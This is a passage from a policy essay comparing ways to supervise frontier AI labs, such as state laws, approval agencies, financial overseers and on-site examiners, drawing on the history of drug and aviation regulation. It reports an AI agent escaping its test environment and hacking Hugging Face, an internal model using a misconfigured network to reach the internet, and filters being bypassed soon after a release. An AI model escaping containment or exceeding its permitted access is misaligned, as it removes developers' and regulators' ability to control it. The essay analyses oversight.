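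An early dispute showed how much depends on a framework's wording. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that OpenAI's framework required for models with high cyber risk. OpenAI said its framework required them only if a model also had long-range autonomy, but conceded that the wording was ambiguous. No known penalty under SB 53 has resulted from this complaint or any other.

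SB 53 defines an incident narrowly. Loss of control over a model counts if it causes death or bodily injury. The OpenAI agent that escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face in the summer of 2026 is not known to have injured anyone. OpenAI might still have had to report it under another part of the definition, though whether that part applies is debatable. It covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls and thereby shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Duball reports that a class action over the incident alleges a breach of California's computer-fraud law and invokes SB 53.

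### New York gives the job to its financial supervisor

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, after legislators agreed to amend it to follow California's law closely. The amendments removed a ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, the closest thing in the bill to a safety standard. Large developers must publish a safety framework and report safety incidents within 72 hours. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

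The Act creates an oversight office inside the New York State Department of Financial Services, which supervises the state's banks and insurers. Large developers must help pay for the office and give it a statement identifying the company and its owners. The office can write rules and will publish an annual report.

New York is therefore putting frontier labs under an existing supervisor from another field, the Department of Financial Services. The department has lawyers who write rules for technical businesses and officials who are used to arguing with large companies. Its 2017 cybersecurity regulation already requires financial firms to report many incidents within 72 hours. The RAISE bill had the same deadline before legislators chose the department, so the match is coincidental, though useful. New York City, by contrast, gave its hiring law to a department that said it was not an expert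 in AI to enforce.

The filings will give the new office a register of frontier labs, but it will have much less power over them than the department has over banks, because labs do not need a licence that New York could revoke.

| | Commerce letter | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | June 2026, lifted the same month | January 2026 | January 2027 |
| Covers | Two models from one company | Developers of the largest models | Developers of the largest models |
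| Body in charge | BIS, with testing by CAISI | Office of Emergency Services receives reports | Office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Permission needed to offer a model | Yes, for foreign users | No | No |
| Penalties | Criminal and civil penalties under export law | Up to $1 million per violation | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million |

From January, California and New York will offer an unusually good test of the hypothesis, because the same companies will owe similar duties to a disaster agency in California and to an office within a financial supervisor in New York. If New York's office asks harder questions, finds more missing reports or writes stricter rules, its place within a financial supervisor is a plausible reason. The test will be imperfect because a lab will probably write one framework for both states, so any improvements New York requires will also benefit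 California.

State legislation is evidence against the hypothesis that binding AI rules are adopted first where a supervisor already exists. California passed a law binding frontier labs before any federal agency used a licensing power against them, although the state had no existing supervisor for the labs. But that law, SB 53, mostly requires labs to disclose what they are doing, and the only American authority known to have taken a frontier model off the market used a licensing power.

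### Bills in Congress

Several proposals would give federal officials clearer powers, and they differ over who should have them.

The Remote Access Security Act, which the House passed in January 2026, would keep the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) in charge of export controls and extend them to foreigners who use controlled American technology over the internet. This would remove much of the legal doubt about the June letter, but BIS would still have no mandate to judge whether a model is safe for Americans to use.

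The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act goes much further. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced it in September 2025. Developers of the most advanced systems would have to join a testing programme at the Department of Energy and hand over materials such as code, training data and model weights on request. They could not deploy a system without complying, and would be fined at least $1 million a day for violations. The department has experience with dangerous technology through its nuclear weapons laboratories, but it has never supervised software companies.

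In early June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75*. The law firm Pillsbury describes what appears to be the same draft as creating a federal framework for AI governance and temporarily overriding some state AI laws.

The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) and the AI Kill Switch Act followed in the summer. The Center for American Progress describes both bills as early attempts to address the problems that the June letter exposed. The center wants Congress to set a clear process for frontier models and let the executive branch restrict one temporarily, as long as officials disclose what they did, courts can review it and Congress can overturn it. Such a statute would give the government a power like the one it used in June and add the procedure that was missing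 then.

None of these proposals had become law by early December 2026, and any that Congress doesn't pass by 3 January 2027 will expire. Sponsors would then have to reintroduce them in the next Congress, which Democrats will control after winning both houses in November. Democrats have already objected to the June letter. At the July hearing, Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, complained that the administration was making major policy through private letters to individual companies.

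The new majorities can hold hearings and demand the August framework without the president's agreement, but to enact a statute they need his signature or a two-thirds vote in both houses. Trump still opposed federal legislation at the end of September, according to Duball. A modest provision would have a better chance inside the annual defense bill, which presidents rarely veto.

Congress will also have to decide whether to override the state laws. Labs would prefer one national rule to 50 different ones, and their complaint about duplicated paperwork is fair. But if Congress overrode SB 53 and the RAISE Act without creating a federal supervisor, frontier labs would no longer be subject to their main binding safety duties in the United States, and would be left with a voluntary framework that the public can't read.

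## Ways to bring frontier labs under a supervisor

Every supervisor in the earlier cases was once new, so frontier labs could get one too. The histories of American drug and aviation regulation show two quite different ways this can happen.

### How drugs and aircraft got their supervisors

In 1906 Congress passed the Pure Food and Drug Act, which banned adulterated and mislabelled products from interstate trade. It gave enforcement to the Bureau of Chemistry, an existing laboratory in the Department of Agriculture. *The Jungle*, Upton Sinclair's novel about Chicago's meat-packing plants, had caused an outcry that year. Some large food companies also wanted a federal law, partly because state laws differed. The bureau could seize a bad product and take its maker to court, but companies didn't need its approval to start selling a product.

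The FDA, which grew out of the bureau, still had no power to approve or reject drugs in 1937, when a company sold a liquid form of a drug for throat infections. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal to approve AI models much as the FAA approves aircraft, recounts that the company had checked the product's flavour, appearance and smell but not whether it was poisonous. It contained a chemical used in antifreeze and killed more than 100 people. The FDA could seize it only because the label called it an "elixir", a name for drugs that contain alcohol, and it contained none. A drug bill had been before Congress since 1933. In 1938 Congress passed a law that made companies submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug, but the FDA had only 60 days to object.

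Thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects, led to the next change. Frances Kelsey, an FDA medical officer, kept the drug off the American market by repeatedly asking for more data, which restarted the 60-day review period. But its American distributor had already given tablets to more than 1,000 doctors for testing, and those tablets caused some of the 17 affected births in the United States. In 1962 Congress extended the review period to 180 days, required proof that drugs work and tightened control over drug testing.

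Aircraft makers and airlines asked for federal regulation in the 1920s because they thought the public would not fly, and nobody would invest, until somebody vouched for the aircraft. The Air Commerce Act of 1926 required the Department of Commerce to license pilots and certify aircraft. Disasters played a larger part in August 1958, when Congress created the independent agency that became the FAA. Two airliners had collided over the Grand Canyon in 1956, killing 128 people, and there were two more collisions in the spring of 1958.

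Drug companies mostly resisted the FDA's new powers, and the government did not require approval before sale until 32 years after the first federal drug law, following a mass poisoning in 1937. Aviation's first federal safety law required licences because the industry wanted them. Both cases are successes, and many disasters have produced no agency. Frontier AI has had no disaster on the scale of the 1937 poisoning, but some of its leaders have asked for regulation. *Certified Safe* lists the chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic among the public supporters of approval for frontier models.

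Both histories also began inside an existing department. In 1906, the Bureau of Chemistry had scientists and a laboratory but could not veto products. The government institutes that test AI models today are in roughly the same position.

### A new agency that approves models

Giving an agency the power to approve models before training or release would require a new statute, because no existing law makes labs ask permission for either. Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) set out an early version of this idea in *Frontier AI Regulation* and gave three reasons for treating frontier models differently from other software: dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, developers cannot reliably prevent misuse, and models can spread quickly once somebody releases or steals them.

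"Frontier AI Regulation: Managing Emerging Risks to Public Safety" argues that regulation would need safety standards, registration and reporting so that officials can see what labs are doing, and some way to make labs comply. For compliance, it considers an authority that can find and punish breaches, or licences for deploying models and perhaps for developing them, but it does not insist on licences. It proposes that labs assess risks before release, let outside experts examine the models, base deployment decisions on the results, and repeat the assessment if new dangers emerge.

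*Certified Safe* is much more specific about procedure. Any model that a lab plans to train with more than a set amount of computing would go through these steps:

1. Before training, the lab describes the model, estimates how its abilities will develop and shows that its security measures are in place. The regulator then authorizes training.
2. During training, which the regulator monitors, the two sides agree on a list of requirements for release and an experiment to test each one.
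3. After training, the lab carries out the experiments and the regulator checks the results.
4. If the model passes, the regulator issues a card that states how the lab may deploy it and what safety work must continue.

The proposal relies on aviation's safety record, but it borrows aviation's procedure without the tests that make it work. The FAA knows how to check a wing, but it still has no settled method for checking neural networks much simpler than a frontier model. *Certified Safe* acknowledges much of this by including in its list of unsolved problems how to write a complete set of requirements and design reliable experiments for them.

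The rule used earlier for landing systems shows that a model can pass a test without a single failure and still give many harmful answers in use. If a model gets 3,000 dangerous requests and gives no harmful answer, its failure rate is probably below 1 in 1,000. If users send it 100,000 such requests a year, it could still give nearly 100 harmful answers. This estimate also assumes that the test requests resemble real ones, but an attacker keeps rewording a request until something works. Amazon's researchers got around Fable 5's filters within days of its release.

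The agency would also have to decide which models to examine. Anderljung and colleagues suggested starting with computing power but admitted that their definition of a frontier model was too imprecise for a regulation. Suppose better methods cut the computing needed for a given ability by two-thirds each year. A model that needs 3 × 10^26 operations now would need 10^26 next year and about 3 × 10^25 the year after, so a fixed threshold of 10^26 would miss it within two years. Lowering the threshold to keep up would bring in more harmless models.

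Approval may also protect the companies that already dominate the market. If each approval cost $30 million, a lab with $20 billion in revenue would spend 0.15 percent of it, and a challenger with $200 million would spend 15 percent. *Certified Safe* argues that few companies can afford to train such models anyway, so the rules would not affect most start-ups. That is a fair point about most start-ups, but the rules would still affect companies like the challenger in this example, which might compete with the leaders.

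A related worry is capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it regulates. Employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft contributed to the 2023 proposal, though contributing did not mean endorsing every claim. CircleID's *Researchers Warn EU AI Rules Are Deepening Reliance on Big Tech* reports the argument that officials' dependence on companies' infrastructure and expertise gives incumbents more influence over how the rules work in practice. People also move between government and industry. In *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), a letter to the British AI minister, the House of Commons committee chair Chi Onwurah objected that the chair of a public research funder was taking a lobbying role at Anthropic while keeping the public post. The funder's chair had also advised the prime minister on AI.

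These objections make the agency harder to build, but they don't show that the labs would be safer without one. The hardest practical problem is probably staff. In *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, Lorica (2026) expects government agencies to struggle to hire enough people who understand these systems, though he doubts that labs can grade their own work. Private testing firms could fill the gap, but he points out that banks paid the rating agencies that gave top grades to bad mortgage securities before the financial crisis. He would prefer something like Underwriters Laboratories, an American organisation with a long tradition of testing how products fail. He supports outside testing even though he is generally cautious about new regulation and prefers to govern AI through existing law in each sector.

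### A unit inside an existing supervisor

New York's RAISE Act puts an office for frontier labs inside the state's financial supervisor, and the EU's AI Office is likewise part of the European Commission. Using an existing host saves part of the 9 units needed for an agency in the earlier worked example, because the host already has lawyers, inspectors, secure filing systems and a payroll. It saves little of the 5 units needed for a statute, because the host's licences cover banks or exporters. A legislature still has to extend the host's powers to labs if the office is to do more than collect reports.

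The unit may also inherit the priorities of the department that houses it. China's internet regulator tests chatbots mostly for what they say, because it already controlled online content. American aviation authorities long had to promote flying as well as make it safe. Congress removed promotion from the FAA's primary duties only in 1996, after a crash that killed 110 people. A unit for frontier labs could face the same conflict inside a department that wants AI companies to invest.

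Britain could instead give powers to its AI Security Institute, which already has experts in testing models but is not a regulator. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), by MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, found that voluntary cooperation guarantees neither access to models before release nor action when the government and a company disagree about safety. The MPs list ten gaps in British policy, including no legal right to examine models, no mandatory incident reports and no power to halt deployment.

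Adding enforcement lawyers to a testing institute is probably easier than adding model testers to an insurance department. But labs may be more open with a body that cannot punish them, so giving the institute powers could make them less candid. A legal right of access would make up for part of that loss. *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that another parliamentary committee wants a new oversight body that covers the whole AI supply chain. Most leading developers are American or Chinese. Whichever body it chooses, Britain could set conditions for offering a model in the country, but it would need the lab's consent or an agreement with the United States to inspect a laboratory in San Francisco.

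### Pressure through banks

Labs sell to companies that already have supervisors. *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* (Wraight, 2026) cites a survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority. High-materiality systems are the ones that matter most to the firms. A bank supervisor can tell a bank to get better contract terms from its AI supplier or to stop using the product. If several large banks ask for the same test results, the lab has a commercial reason to provide them.

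Europe and Britain go further by letting financial authorities oversee important technology suppliers directly. Under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, financial firms keep registers of their technology contracts. The three European supervisory authorities for banking, insurance and markets use these registers to identify suppliers whose failure would disrupt much of the financial system. ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025) announced the first list in November 2025.

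No dedicated frontier lab had been designated by early December 2026. The EU's list of 19 suppliers includes Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft, but not OpenAI or Anthropic, according to Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026). At a conference in Paris on 2 December, officials indicated that AI developers would probably meet the criteria in future but gave no timetable.

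In Britain, the Treasury designates critical third parties, usually on the advice of the Bank of England and the FCA. It named the same three cloud businesses and Oracle in July 2026, and added BlackRock, Bloomberg and three other suppliers in November (Wraight, 2026, *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*). In January, Parliament's Treasury Committee had called on it to designate the major AI and cloud providers by the end of the year, according to Morrison Foerster's *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties*. Of those two groups, the Treasury has so far designated only cloud providers.

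| | EU (DORA) | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|
| Who designates | The three European supervisory authorities | The Treasury |
| Suppliers named | 19 | 9 |
| Dedicated frontier labs | None | None |
| Main powers | Information requests, inspections, recommendations and some fines | Rules, information requests, investigations and enforcement |

Google is a partial exception because its parent company also develops frontier models. But British oversight covers only the services that matter to the financial system, so it would extend to Google's training of a new model only if the training affected one of those services.

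Overseeing suppliers requires experts in outages, cyberattacks and contracts, whom financial authorities already employ or know how to hire. According to PayTechLaw's *European Supervisory Authorities publish list of critical ICT third‑party providers*, the EU planned to start with about 30 supervisors across all the designated companies. An overseer's recommendations do not bind the supplier, but as a last resort national authorities can put pressure on it through its customers, by making financial firms suspend their use of the service. Clancy and Pielichata (2026), in *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list*, report that European control over American cloud providers could be limited even where the list includes their EU subsidiaries.

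The bigger limitation is that these regimes are meant to keep financial services running. A model that never goes offline but gives expert help with a biological weapon could pass a resilience inspection. Keeping services running can even conflict with preventing harm. In June 2026, Anthropic obeyed an order meant to contain a danger by switching off Fable 5 within hours. A bank that depended on the model would have suffered the kind of sudden outage that DORA exists to prevent.

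The DORA official cited by Business Quarter says AI companies have still shown interest in joining, and PayTechLaw notes that suppliers can apply voluntarily. Aircraft makers in the 1920s had a similar motive, because an inspector's approval reassures customers. A lab that wants to sell to cautious banks might gain more from oversight than it loses.

### Supervising the company

Bank supervisors examine how a bank makes loans, who can stop a bad one and whether anybody checks, rather than approving each loan. Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argued in a 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment that frontier AI regulation should similarly cover companies rather than individual models. The rules could then apply based on how much a company spends on AI research, which would avoid relying on a computing threshold that becomes outdated as methods improve.

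California's SB 53 already contains a little of this, since its heaviest duties depend partly on a company's revenue. A full version would need a statute that gives examiners a right to enter, a right to see records and the power to order changes. On a visit to a lab, they might ask for:

- a list of the models that staff use internally, and what each one has permission to do;
- the results of tests for dangerous abilities, including tests that the lab stopped early;
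- records of what AI agents did on the lab's own systems;
- evidence of who could have halted a training run, and whether anybody ever did.

An incident at OpenAI shows why these records matter. In September 2026, according to Lorica, an internal model exploited a badly configured network to gain limited internet access, and OpenAI paused some training while it strengthened its safeguards. No one had sought approval to release that model, so an agency that examined only release applications would have had nothing to review. Lorica also reports that Anthropic has given researchers from METR, a nonprofit evaluator, access similar to an employee's. This access resembles what an examiner would need, except that Anthropic can withdraw it.

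Examiners would need to understand training, computer security and how organisations go wrong. They would depend less on a single decisive test than an approval agency would, but they would still have to judge the quality of the lab's own tests. On-site examiners could also miss problems, as the OCC's did at JPMorgan during the London Whale affair. A lab with excellent committees could still release a dangerous model.

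Company supervision also has little effect on a model after the lab publishes its weights. It would miss a small company that builds something dangerous on top of a published model but spends too little to qualify for supervision.

### A dangerous model that only the lab uses

Suppose a lab in California finishes training a model in March and plans to release a version in September. In the meantime, 500 of its engineers use the model to write code and run experiments for the next one. The AI Security Institute wrote in a letter of 29 November 2026 that companies are already using AI to build their next models. The British prime minister quoted the letter in an exchange published in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026).

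On 10 March a tester finds that the model can break into the control systems of a power station without human help. Nobody has been hurt and nothing has escaped. The lab's managers think the internal network is secure and let the engineers carry on.

| Supervisor | When it would learn | Could it stop internal use? |
|---|---|---|
| Agency that approves releases only | When the lab applies, perhaps in August | No |
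| Agency on the *Certified Safe* plan | In March, if monitoring works and the lab is honest | Yes |
| Reporting office inside an existing supervisor | At the next report, if the duty covers internal models | No |
| Overseer of suppliers to finance | Probably never, unless a financial service is affected | No |
| Company supervisor with examiners in the lab | Within days or weeks | Yes, if its statute allows such orders |

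The financial overseer does worst because no bank uses the model. If the European authorities had designated the lab, they could inspect it, but they would be examining the services it sells to banks. The agency that approves releases would eventually see the test result and could refuse the September launch, but by then the model would have been used for five months to help build its successor.

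Under the *Certified Safe* plan, the regulator would have followed the model's training, and using the model internally without permission would break the rules. But the proposal lists unsanctioned internal use first among its enforcement problems. From outside the lab, an engineer using an unapproved model looks much the same as one using an approved model. The regulator would need access to the lab's records or an employee willing to report the breach, so this version of prior approval needs much of what a company supervisor has.

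Under existing law, California would probably be the first government to learn of the danger. SB 53 requires summaries of internal risks every three months by default, so one might arrive by June, but the state could not order the engineers to stop. The British MPs list weak controls on internal deployment among their ten gaps, and in September Onwurah asked the AI minister what reporting requirements applied to incidents like the Hugging Face hack.

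Instead of banning the model outright, a supervisor could order the lab to disconnect it from the internet, take it off the work on its successor and let only a small team study it in isolation. This is close to the middle of Braithwaite's pyramid, and a lab would find it easier to accept than a complete shutdown. But if finding a dangerous ability sets the lab back by months, its managers have a reason not to look very hard. Requiring the lab to test, and allowing outsiders to repeat the tests, would reduce that temptation.

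Drug law had a similar gap for testing before approval until the thalidomide case. Today a company must send the FDA its plan and wait 30 days before it gives a new drug to its first volunteers. A comparable rule for AI would require labs to evaluate an internal model before using it to develop the next one. Lorica considers this practical, at least in principle, but asks who would set the criteria and decide whether the model had passed. A drug trial has a clear first day, but engineers may start using a model while it is still in training, so the rule would also have to define when internal use begins.
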